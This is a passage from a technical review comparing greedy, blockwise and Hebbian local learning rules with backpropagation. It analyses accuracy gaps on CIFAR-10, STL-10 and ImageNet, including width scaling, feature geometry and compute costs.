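These results show that good ImageNet features do not require a gradient through the whole network, but not that training single layers is enough. Within each block, backpropagation still runs through a head and 9 to 18 convolutional layers, so each block is deeper than most of the complete networks in the layer-by-layer experiments. Siddiqui and colleagues expect their method to fail with single layers. Merging two blocks improved accuracy, so they infer that splitting the network into more blocks would reduce it.

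Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu (2026), in *LocalProp*, divided networks into much smaller parts. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer one layer at a time. In this type of network, image patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. They also split a ResNet-50 into 14 groups, most with three convolutional layers. Each part learned to predict its own features for hidden regions of an image. Linear probes on ImageNet then scored only 8.3% for the transformer and 11.9% for the ResNet-50.

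We can't attribute all of this to the fine cuts, because the loss also differs from that of Barlow Twins, and Grigore and colleagues list no end-to-end network with the same loss and probe. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, their rerun of Greedy InfoMax scored only 3.1%, while Xiong and colleagues had got 64.7% from a version with SimCLR's loss. Grigore and colleagues limited their reruns of other methods to 72 hours on one graphics card, so short training may explain much of that difference.

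Their cleaner experiment varies how many transformer layers share a gradient, though it uses labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76.7% with one layer at a time, 86.2% with four and 87.3% with all 12. Training four layers at a time closed 90% of the gap between one layer and all 12, and used 58% less memory than full backpropagation. With one layer at a time, probe accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and then levelled off, but with full backpropagation it kept rising.

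The same levelling off appears without labels. In *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, Römer and Dickscheid (2026) trained 12-layer transformers, divided into four blocks of three layers or six blocks of two, on short videos of human actions. They hid 90% of each video and trained each block to reconstruct the missing parts through its own four-layer decoder. Probe accuracy was within 2 points of end-to-end training in a small network and within 4 points in one twice as wide. Using six blocks instead of four lowered probe accuracy by less than 2 points.

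But the last of the four blocks added almost nothing, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Its output scored above 0.98 against its input on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The features were still worse than those of the end-to-end network, so there was still room to improve. Final accuracy can therefore be close to the end-to-end network's even when the upper part of the stack does little. The decoders were also deeper than the blocks they trained, so each gradient passed through at least six transformer layers.

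Language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment, give a similar result at a larger scale. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) cut a 24-layer transformer with about 400 million weights into blocks, each with its own prediction loss. With the simplest heads, the final loss was 1.7% higher than with end-to-end training when they used two blocks, and 4.6% higher when they used four. In a smaller model, where they tracked each block closely, the first of the four blocks did nearly as well as the whole stack.

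More elaborate heads reduced the four-block gap in the larger model to 3.1%. Training the first block to predict two steps ahead instead of one reduced it to 2.6%, but training the later blocks to do so as well widened it. As in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, the first block seems to need different training from the rest, and here it benefited from a less immediately useful target.

Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, report that training blocks independently caused no loss of performance in several kinds of transformer. They treat the layers of a residual network as successive steps in removing noise and train each block on its own part of that process. Unlike the methods above, this gives every block a distinct job. However, the result only covers how well the finished networks do their tasks, and does not show whether blocks trained this way learn a hierarchy of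 visual features without labels.

### Widening separately trained layers

In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, the most direct test of width, Syon Mansur and Joel Zylberberg compared greedy training, which trains each layer separately, with end-to-end training in convolutional networks of four and eight layers. They reasoned that a wider layer would have to discard less information, and noted that the brain has few processing stages but very many neurons in each. SoftHebb had already needed progressively wider layers to benefit from depth, but there was no end-to-end network trained with the same loss to compare it with.

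The four-layer network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels at its base width, and the eight-layer network has two layers of each size. Mansur and Zylberberg multiplied all the channel counts by factors from 0.25 to 16, and up to 32 for the four-layer network. They used the Barlow Twins loss on CIFAR-10 for both end-to-end and greedy training. They trained the end-to-end networks for 1,000 passes through the data. For greedy training, they divided the 1,000 passes among the layers, so they trained each layer of the four-layer network for 250 passes and then froze it.

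In greedy training, each layer learns by gradient descent through a projector, a head with two fully connected layers that is discarded before the next layer is trained. The projector has 256 outputs, so $\lambda$ was raised to 0.1632 to keep the two parts of the loss in about the same balance as in the original. This training is local to each layer but far from Hebbian, since it needs gradient descent through the projector, two altered copies of each image, and correlations over a batch of 512.

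Mansur and Zylberberg chose the learning rate, the projector size and $\lambda$ to give the end-to-end networks the highest accuracy, then used the same settings for greedy training, so any bias from tuning should favour backpropagation. They measured accuracy by averaging each channel over the image and applying a nearest-neighbour probe that used the 200 most similar training images.

Widening helped greedy training much more than end-to-end training:

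| Network | Change in width | Greedy gain (points) | End-to-end gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 1 to 32 times | 14.76 | 7.97 |
| Eight layers | 1 to 16 times | 12.01 | 0.07 |

The accuracies at each width show how the gap closes in the four-layer network. The middle column comes from an extra check in which the learning rate fell gradually to zero. (The figures appear to come from single runs, so the gains differ slightly from the averages above.)

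| Width | End to end (%) | End to end, falling learning rate (%) | Greedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.37 | 55.52 | 50.40 |
| 1 | 67.69 | 66.58 | 63.60 |
| 4 | 75.85 | 75.43 | 71.98 |
| 8 | 77.32 | 77.88 | 75.37 |
| 16 | 77.83 | 77.88 | 77.03 |
| 32 | 75.39 | 77.08 | 78.29 |

At 32 times the base width, greedy training did better in all three pairs of runs. The network is then very large for its task, with about 396 million convolutional weights compared with 0.4 million at the base width. The number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the width multiplier.

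### How much the crossover means

Part of greedy training's lead at the largest width comes from the end-to-end network getting worse late in training. In one run, it peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes and then fell to 75.39%. The greedy network peaked at 78.29% after 920 passes and stayed close to that. Comparing the peaks instead of the final results reduces the gap to only 0.86 percentage points.

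There is a case for using the final scores, because finding the best point in training takes labels, which an unsupervised learner would not have. But the falling learning rate removed most of the decline without labels, and it cut greedy training's lead from 2.9 points to 1.2. At their own best widths, the two methods differ by only 0.4 points (78.29% against 77.88%). Widening the layers evidently lets greedy training catch up in this network, but there is little evidence that greedy training does better.

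The decline also explains the odd figure of 0.07 points for the eight-layer network. Extra width did help end-to-end training there, but the wide networks later lost the accuracy they had gained. Their best scores stayed above those of greedy training. Mansur and Zylberberg could not train eight-layer networks wide enough to see whether greedy training would eventually overtake end-to-end training.

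With SimCLR's loss, end-to-end training stayed ahead at every width in the four-layer network. The gap was 2.3 points at the base width, 1.8 points at 16 times that width and 0.3 points at 32 times. Most of the narrowing happened in the last step, which rests on a single run for each method. With smaller crops allowed in the altered copies, the gap at the largest width was 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100 with Barlow Twins, greedy training overtook end-to-end training in the widest networks, again in a single run.

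A linear probe might also recover some of what the end-to-end networks seem to lose, because it tolerates useless features better than a nearest-neighbour vote does. The study includes no untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of greedy training's 14.76-point gain reflects better learning.

### The geometry of the features

At the largest width, the end-to-end networks reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than the greedy networks but had lower accuracy. The loss rewards features that change little when an image is cropped or recoloured and that do not duplicate one another. Beyond some point, lowering it further no longer helps separate the classes.

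To see what changed, Mansur and Zylberberg computed two measures from a recent theory of how neural activity supports classification. Both start from the average feature vector of each class.

Signal-signal factorisation measures how evenly the differences between class averages are spread over independent directions. Three class averages on a line differ in one direction, while three at the corners of an equilateral triangle differ equally in two. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the measure runs from 1/9, when all the averages lie on one line, to 1, when they differ equally in nine directions.

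Signal-noise factorisation compares the differences between class averages with the scatter of images within each class. It includes only scatter along the directions of those differences, because scatter in other directions does not blur the boundaries between classes. According to the theory, a classifier can make fewer errors when both measures are high.

In the end-to-end networks, signal-signal factorisation increased with width up to 4 times the base width and then fell, while signal-noise factorisation levelled off at 16 times. In the greedy networks, both kept rising, and at 16 and 32 times the base width both were higher than in the end-to-end networks. In the widest end-to-end network, signal-signal factorisation peaked after 160 passes and signal-noise factorisation after 220, shortly before accuracy peaked. Signal-signal factorisation then fell steadily. In the greedy network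 of the same width, both measures rose with each added layer and ended above the end-to-end network's peaks. This is the study's best evidence that wide greedy networks do more than avoid a late decline. It also suggests that each of the four layers contributes.

The measures do not fully account for the accuracies. At 16 times the base width, greedy training does better on both measures but is still 0.8 points less accurate than end-to-end training. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing the early layers preserves class structure that long end-to-end training gradually removes, since nothing in the Barlow Twins loss refers to classes. They did not test this, but one could freeze the early layers of an end-to-end network at its peak and see whether the decline stops.

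## Results on STL-10 and ImageNet and the causes of the gap

Mansur and Zylberberg compared greedy and end-to-end training on images only 32 pixels wide. Larger images are a harder test, and ImageNet, with a thousand classes, is the hardest test commonly used for local rules. In the two large tables below, "labels" refers only to labels used to learn the features, since every method also needs labels to train its final classifier.

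### STL-10

The STL-10 results come mostly from the original papers and from collections by Journé and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. VGG networks are plain stacks of small convolutions, and VGG-6 is the six-layer network that Illing and colleagues used for CLAPP.

| Method | Rung of locality | Labels | Network | Accuracy (%) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | None | No | SoftHebb's, 4 layers | 68.2 | 2022 |
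| Hard competition | Strictly local | No | SoftHebb's, 4 layers | 54.8 | 2022 |
| Hard competition, whitened images | Strictly local | No | Copy of SoftHebb's | 70.8 | 2025 |
| SoftHebb | Strictly local | No | SoftHebb's, 4 layers | 76.2 | 2022 |
| LPL | Layer-local | No | VGG-11 | 63.2 | 2023 |
| CLAPP | Layer-local | No | VGG-6 | 73.6 | 2020 |
| Self-contrastive Forward-Forward | Layer-local | No | 4 layers | 77.3 | 2024 |
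| CLAPP++ | Layer-local | No | VGG-6 | 78.7 | 2026 |
| CLAPP++, both references | Layer-local plus top-layer activity | No | VGG-6 | 79.6 | 2026 |
| Greedy InfoMax | Block-local | No | ResNet-50, three modules | 81.9 | 2019 |
| CLAPP++ loss | End-to-end | No | VGG-6 | 80.4 | 2026 |
| InfoNCE loss | End-to-end | No | VGG-6 | 82.0 | 2026 |
| SimCLR (history) | End-to-end | No | ResNet-18 | 86.3 | 2020 |
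| SimCLR (history) | End-to-end | No | ResNet-50 | 91.5 | 2020 |
| Supervised backpropagation | End-to-end | Yes | SoftHebb's, 4 layers | 74.5 | 2022 |

The best layer-by-layer result is 12 points below SimCLR in a ResNet-50, but little of that gap comes from training the layers separately. Training the six-layer network end to end with InfoNCE, the kind of loss SimCLR uses, beats the best CLAPP++ result by only 2.4 points. The other 9.5 points come from SimCLR's deeper network, projection head and longer training (1,000 passes through the data). None of the layer-by-layer results comes from a network as deep as the ResNet-50.

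The rules are also hard to tell apart on STL-10, where SoftHebb's untrained network scores only about 11 points below the best layer-by-layer result. The differences are much larger on ImageNet.

### The first tests on ImageNet

Bartunov and colleagues were the first to test biologically motivated rules on ImageNet, in 2018. All their rules used labels. One was feedback alignment, which sends the output error down through fixed random weights. The others were versions of target propagation, which sends down a desired activity instead of an error. In difference target propagation, layer $l$ receives the target

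$$\hat h_l = g(\hat h_{l+1}) + \big[h_l - g(h_{l+1})\big]$$

where $g$ is a learned approximate inverse of the layer above and $\hat h_{l+1}$ is that layer's own target. If $g$ were a perfect inverse, the bracket would be zero, and $\hat h_l$ would be exactly the activity that produces $\hat h_{l+1}$. The bracket corrects for the errors of an imperfect one. Each layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activity closer to its target.

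Several of these rules came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fell far behind it on ImageNet. Feedback alignment reached 6.9% accuracy there and the best version of target propagation 1.7%, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation in the same network. Direct feedback alignment could not run because its return connections from the output to every unit did not fit in 16 gigabytes of memory.

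The backpropagation result was low because the network, unlike a convolutional network, did not share weights between positions. Bartunov and colleagues wanted an architecture that a brain could have, which meant storing separate weights for every position, so they had to use fewer channels. They suggested that the rules might need more careful tuning in deep networks, and that years of research had adapted standard architectures to backpropagation. They thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could not work on ImageNet.

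Within months, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) replied in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* that the unshared weights had made the test too restrictive. They used ordinary convolutional networks and added a rule called sign-symmetry, in which each return weight has the same sign as the forward weight but not the same size.

| ImageNet accuracy (%), with labels | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
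|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Feedback alignment, backpropagation in the last layer | 27.0 | – |
| Sign-symmetry | 62.1 | 52.4 |
| Backpropagation | 66.9 | 50.9 |

Sign-symmetry came within five points of backpropagation in one network and slightly beat it in the other. The results give only limited support to the argument about architecture. Moving to a ResNet-18 raised backpropagation's accuracy from 28.6% to 66.9% but feedback alignment's only from 6.9% to 9.5%, so most of sign-symmetry's improvement came from a better return signal.

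Signs may be enough because they preserve much of the direction of the weights. If a unit's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine similarity between the weights and their signs is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. The similarity between the weights and unrelated random numbers is about zero. Sign-symmetry therefore starts with a roughly correct return path, whereas in feedback alignment the forward weights must first adapt to the random return weights. However, sign-symmetry still requires each return connection to match the sign of its forward counterpart, which is a mild form of weight transport.

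### Strictly local rules on ImageNet

The rules in these early tests used labels and sent information from the output down to every layer. SoftHebb does neither, and it reached 27.3% on ImageNet with a five-layer network, compared with 14.0% for the same network with untrained weights. This 13-point margin is larger than the one on STL-10.

Journé and colleagues got this result from a single run. They shrank the images to 160 × 160 pixels and trained the convolutional layers on a random tenth of the dataset, about 128,000 images. They lacked the resources to train the same network with backpropagation, so the closest comparison in their paper is SimCLR in a ResNet-18, which scored 30.0% after 100 passes through the data. SoftHebb almost matched that score, but the run was probably a poor example of end-to-end self-supervised learning, since Xiong and colleagues got 65.7% from SimCLR in a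 ResNet-50 after the same number of passes.

In January 2026, Hua and colleagues made the missing comparison by training the same architecture with SoftHebb and with supervised backpropagation. They also tested two FastHebb rules, one using soft competition and the other a Hebbian form of principal component analysis, in a network whose width grows slowly across its four convolutional layers. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the classifier's five best guesses.

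| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | 26.1 | 41.1 |
| Backpropagation, SoftHebb's network | 58.8 | 80.5 |
| FastHebb, soft competition | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| FastHebb, principal components | 19.4 | 42.2 |
| Backpropagation, FastHebb's network | 56.6 | 79.6 |

The SoftHebb score is close to the original 27.3%, and backpropagation scores more than twice as high. Hua and colleagues describe only a three-layer SoftHebb network, so their ImageNet version may differ from the original. The principal-component rule is nearly seven points behind SoftHebb in top-1 accuracy but slightly ahead in top-5 accuracy.

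FastHebb's soft-competition rule may have done worse than no learning. It scores 4.8%, while untrained weights in SoftHebb's network score 14.0%. The comparison is only suggestive, because Hua and colleagues list no untrained version of FastHebb's network. However, backpropagation scores just two points lower in FastHebb's network than in SoftHebb's.

### What a labelled direction signal adds

Hua and colleagues' own method, Global-guided Hebbian Learning, reached 73.1% on ImageNet in a ResNet-50. Backpropagation reached 76.0%. This is by far the highest ImageNet score for a method with "Hebbian" in its name, but it does not show that local rules can learn without labels. In the notation used for SoftHebb, where $y_k$ is a unit's share and $u_k$ its weighted input, the update is

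$$\Delta w_{ik} = -\eta\;\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ik}}\right)\big|\,y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik})\,\big|$$

The published algorithm omits the minus sign, so the update as written would increase the loss. The method uses local activity, through the Hebbian rule, to set the size of each weight change, and the gradient to set its direction. For example, if the Hebbian rule proposes changes of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 to three weights, and the loss would fall if the first two decreased and the third increased, the method changes them by −0.4, −0.1 and +0.2.

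The loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the correct labels, and computing the sign of its gradient takes a full backward pass, so the method has the same weight transport and update locking as backpropagation. Hua and colleagues present the sign as a stand-in for neuromodulators such as dopamine, which can reverse the direction of plasticity. But a neuromodulator reaches many synapses at once, while the method computes a separate sign for each weight.

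The method is still useful for finding out what local learning lacks. Hua and colleagues removed the Hebbian part, so that every weight moved by the same amount in the direction of the sign. Together with their results for purely local rules, this gives the following comparison:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | SoftHebb's network | FastHebb's network | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule only | 80.4 | 55.2 | – |
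| Direction only | 81.0 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Both | 86.4 | 84.0 | 86.7 |
| Backpropagation | 87.0 | 84.7 | – |

In SoftHebb's network, the local rule and the direction signal do about equally well alone, and together they almost match backpropagation. In FastHebb's network, which suits local learning less well, adding the direction signal to the local rule raises accuracy by nearly 29 points. The direction signal also keeps accuracy stable in very deep networks, at 86.7% with 20 layers, 87.2% with 110 and 87.0% with 1,202.

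The Hebbian part's contribution is less clear. The direction-only version takes fixed steps without momentum or the other aids that such methods normally use, so it is a weak baseline. Perhaps any sensible way of varying the step size would have helped as much. Randomly shuffling the step sizes among the weights would test this.

On ImageNet, adding the direction signal raised accuracy from 26.1% to 53.7% in SoftHebb's network and from 4.8% to 50.8% in FastHebb's. These gains combine the effects of two changes, because the signal adds both labels and information about later layers. There is no direction-only run on ImageNet to separate them.

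### Forward-Forward with labels

In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) trained convolutional networks on ImageNet with a version of Forward-Forward that gives every layer the labels but no information from the layers above. This helps separate the effect of labels from the effect of information from above.

Earlier versions for convolutional networks gave each class its own group of channels in every layer, which becomes impractical with a thousand classes. Gong and colleagues instead divide each channel's map into patches and compute the goodness of each patch. A fixed random matrix turns these values into one score per class. Each layer then adjusts its weights to raise the correct class's score, without passing a gradient to the layer below.

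The method used a label for every image at every layer, but in an eight-layer VGG network it reached only 23.0% accuracy on ImageNet, about half of backpropagation's 46.2%. In an 11-layer VGG network it reached 26.2%, slightly below what SoftHebb had reached without labels in a different and much wider network.

Newer Forward-Forward papers report higher accuracy, but on ImageNet-100, which has only 100 of ImageNet's thousand classes. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports 49.4% with a VGG-11, and *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 71.6% with a VGG-16. There, measuring goodness separately for each channel gave 64.9%. Accounting for how channels vary together and measuring goodness at several spatial scales added the other 6.7 points. A better local objective evidently helps, but neither result shows how much of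 the gap would remain on the full dataset.

### ImageNet side by side

End-to-end self-supervised learning has improved greatly since SimCLR. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% on ImageNet for a linear probe on a vision transformer with seven billion weights, which learned its features from images alone. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scores 87.3%. The best supervised network in the same comparison scores 89.5%, under a slightly different protocol. With backpropagation, a large network and enough images, features learned without labels can therefore support high accuracy on ImageNet.

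| Method | Rung of locality | Labels | Network | Accuracy (%) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | None | No | SoftHebb's, 5 layers | 14.0 | 2022 |
| Krotov and Hopfield's rule | Strictly local | No | 1 layer, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 15.9 | 2019 |
| SoftHebb | Strictly local | No | SoftHebb's, 5 layers | 27.3 | 2022 |
| SoftHebb, repeated | Strictly local | No | SoftHebb's | 26.1 | 2026 |
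| FastHebb, soft competition | Strictly local | No | FastHebb's, 4 convolutional layers | 4.8 | 2026 |
| FastHebb, principal components | Layer-local | No | FastHebb's, 4 convolutional layers | 19.4 | 2026 |
| CLAPP++, best version | Layer-local or nearly so | No | Convolutional | 44.2 | 2026 |
| LocalProp | Block-local, about 3 layers each | No | ResNet-50 | 11.9 | 2026 |
| Blockwise Barlow Twins | Block-local, four blocks | No | ResNet-50 | 70.5 | 2023 |
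| SimCLR (history) | End-to-end | No | ResNet-50 | 69.8 | 2020 |
| DINOv3 | End-to-end | No | Transformer, 7 billion weights | 88.4 | 2025 |
| Forward-Forward | Layer-local | Yes | VGG-11 | 26.2 | 2025 |
| Target propagation | End-to-end, through targets | Yes | Unshared weights | 1.7 | 2018 |
| Feedback alignment | End-to-end, random return weights | Yes | Unshared weights | 6.9 | 2018 |
| Feedback alignment | End-to-end, random return weights | Yes | ResNet-18 | 9.5 | 2018 |
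| Sign-symmetry | End-to-end, return weights with matching signs | Yes | ResNet-18 | 62.1 | 2018 |
| Global-guided Hebbian | End-to-end | Yes | SoftHebb's | 53.7 | 2026 |
| Global-guided Hebbian | End-to-end | Yes | ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 2026 |
| Backpropagation | End-to-end | Yes | SoftHebb's | 58.8 | 2026 |
| Backpropagation | End-to-end | Yes | ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 2026 |

The SimCLR figure comes from a run by Xiong and colleagues. Journé and colleagues list 76.5% for SimCLR in a ResNet-50, but that figure appears to be for a version four times as wide.

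The networks differ so much that the most informative number is the gap between a method and backpropagation in the same network. All the backpropagation runs below use labels.

| Points behind backpropagation in the same network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | 6.6 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| FastHebb, soft competition | 29.5 | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| FastHebb, principal components | 17.0 | 20.0 | 37.2 |
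| Forward-Forward with labels, VGG-8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 23.1 |
| Global-guided Hebbian, SoftHebb's network | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

The gap widens only a little between 10 and 100 classes of small images. On ImageNet it widens by 15 to 25 points for the methods that get no information from later layers, and by about four points for the one that does. Compared with either CIFAR dataset, ImageNet has more classes, larger images and about 25 times as many training images, and no experiment has varied these three factors separately.

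### Shallow networks

SoftHebb reaches 26.1% accuracy, 49.9 percentage points below the 76.0% of a ResNet-50 trained with backpropagation. The choice of network explains 17.2 of those points, since backpropagation reaches only 58.8% in SoftHebb's network. The remaining 32.7 points separate the two methods in the same network, so a difference in depth cannot explain them.

Depth could still become the main limit if someone solved the other problems. Journé and colleagues say it is unclear how to apply SoftHebb to standard deep architectures, and Inoue and colleagues found that extra layers generally lowered accuracy with their own Hebbian rule. On ImageNet, Hua and colleagues tested VGG-16 and the ResNets only with their own method and backpropagation, so it is unknown how well a purely local rule would work in those networks.

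### No signal from later layers

Several experiments have tested what a layer loses when it learns without information about what later layers need. The cleanest evidence on ImageNet comes from methods that all train a ResNet-18 with labels. Random return weights gave 9.5% accuracy, and return weights with the right signs gave 62.1%. Gong and colleagues also list 69.2% for recursive local representation alignment, a 2023 method that gives each layer a target derived from the layer above. Backpropagation scores between 66.9% and 69.6% in this network, depending on the study. Layers evidently don't need an exact gradient, but they do much better with a roughly correct signal from above.

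Forward-Forward's 23-point deficit seems to confirm this, because both methods in that comparison use labels. However, part of the deficit must come from a crude local objective. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a better classifier on each module recovered much of the accuracy lost by training the modules separately.

With a good objective, training parts of a network separately can reduce accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the best CLAPP++ is 4.3 points behind end-to-end training with the same loss, and a ResNet-50 trained as four separate blocks is about one point behind. In the artificial grammars that Delrocq and colleagues and Korchinski and colleagues studied, separate training did not increase the number of examples needed. If these results carry over to SoftHebb, the missing signal explains only a minor part of its 32.8-point deficit. Nobody has tested whether they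 do, and all these experiments used losses that backpropagation can minimise, while SoftHebb's competition has no such loss for a whole network.

### Frequent patterns instead of objects

A rule like SoftHebb's assigns its units to patterns that occur often, whether or not they help to identify an object. CLAPP++ also learns which images belong together. It reaches 44.2% on ImageNet, 17 points above SoftHebb without labels. This is the strongest sign that the objective matters more than whether the layers are trained separately. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the two methods use different networks and the best CLAPP++ may also use feedback from the top layer.

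In the only controlled test, on STL-10, Halvagal and Zenke removed the predictive term from LPL and kept its Hebbian and decorrelating terms, and accuracy fell from 63.2% to 27.0%. The lack of a predictive term is therefore a well-established cause of low accuracy for one rule on a small dataset, and a plausible cause on ImageNet.

How it would produce such a large gap on ImageNet is conjecture. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, which differ in details such as ear shape. These details appear in few of a photograph's patches, so a competitive layer may use its units for fur, grass and edges instead. By this reasoning, the gap should also grow when the classes become finer, yet SoftHebb's gap is only one point larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation may have had too little data to gain a larger lead on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 labelled images per class, compared with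 about 1,280 in ImageNet.

Labels also account for some of the 32.8-point gap, because the 58.8% for backpropagation in SoftHebb's network comes from supervised training with 1.28 million labels. *DINOv3* shows that a huge network can perform well without labels, but it doesn't show how much labels help a network with only a few layers.

### The cost of width

SoftHebb gains from depth only if its layers widen, and on ImageNet this becomes very expensive. Journé and colleagues start with 48 channels instead of their usual 96 and multiply the number by four at each layer. The number of weights in a layer is the filter's area times the channels coming in times the channels going out:

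| Layer | Filter size | Channels in | Channels out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 3 | 48 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 3 × 3 | 48 | 192 | 82,944 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 192 | 768 | 1.3 million |
| 4 | 3 × 3 | 768 | 3,072 | 21.2 million |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 3,072 | 12,288 | 943.7 million |

The last layer holds almost 98% of the network's 966 million weights. With 3 × 3 filters like those in the three layers below, it would have 340 million. An entire ResNet-50, which reaches 76.0% when trained with backpropagation, has about 25 million. Starting from 96 channels, as on the smaller datasets, would have raised the last layer to 3.8 billion weights, which is probably why this network starts with fewer channels.

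Computation grows more slowly than the number of weights because pooling leaves about a quarter of the positions at each step. With the same filter size, each layer takes about four times as many multiplications as the one before. The fifth layer alone still takes 60 to 95 billion multiplications per image, depending on how the pooling treats the borders, compared with about four billion for an entire ResNet-50.

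If the width doubled at each layer instead of quadrupling, the fifth layer would have 7.4 million weights, 128 times fewer. But SoftHebb was less accurate on CIFAR-10 when the width doubled.

The resources required can be calculated directly, but nobody has tested whether the narrow start lowered accuracy on ImageNet by reporting results for different widths there. Width also cannot explain the gap between SoftHebb and backpropagation in the same network, though it does make adding more layers of this kind an impractical way to close that gap.

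### Less tuning

Bartunov and colleagues suggested that biologically motivated rules might do badly on ImageNet because far fewer people have worked on them. Xiao and colleagues tested part of this idea by using standard architectures. Feedback alignment's accuracy still remained below 10% unless backpropagation trained the last layer, so an unsuitable architecture was not the main problem for that rule.

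SoftHebb has had no comparable test. Journé and colleagues describe an extensive search for good settings on CIFAR-10, but none on ImageNet. Replacing the function between layers with an ordinary rectifier lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly ten points, and the best function may well be different for larger images and five layers. Hua and colleagues' similar score doesn't rule this out, because a repeat with similar settings would have the same weakness.

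Training on only a tenth of ImageNet's images may also have hurt SoftHebb's results, but probably not by much. At 20 images per update, it made about 6,400 updates, more than the roughly 5,000 that were enough on CIFAR-10. Passi and colleagues' principal-component network also gained little from more images, at least in predicting brain responses.

Better tuning could plausibly add several points, but the 33-point gap is far larger than the gain from any single setting so far. The compute required also makes this hard to test, because each trial means training a layer with almost a billion weights and then a linear classifier with 200 to 300 million more.

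Training SoftHebb's ImageNet network end to end with a self-supervised loss would make the other causes easier to separate. If the network scored close to 58.8%, labels would explain little of the gap and the local rule would explain most of it. A score near 27% would mean that SoftHebb already gets about as much from this network as backpropagation can without labels.
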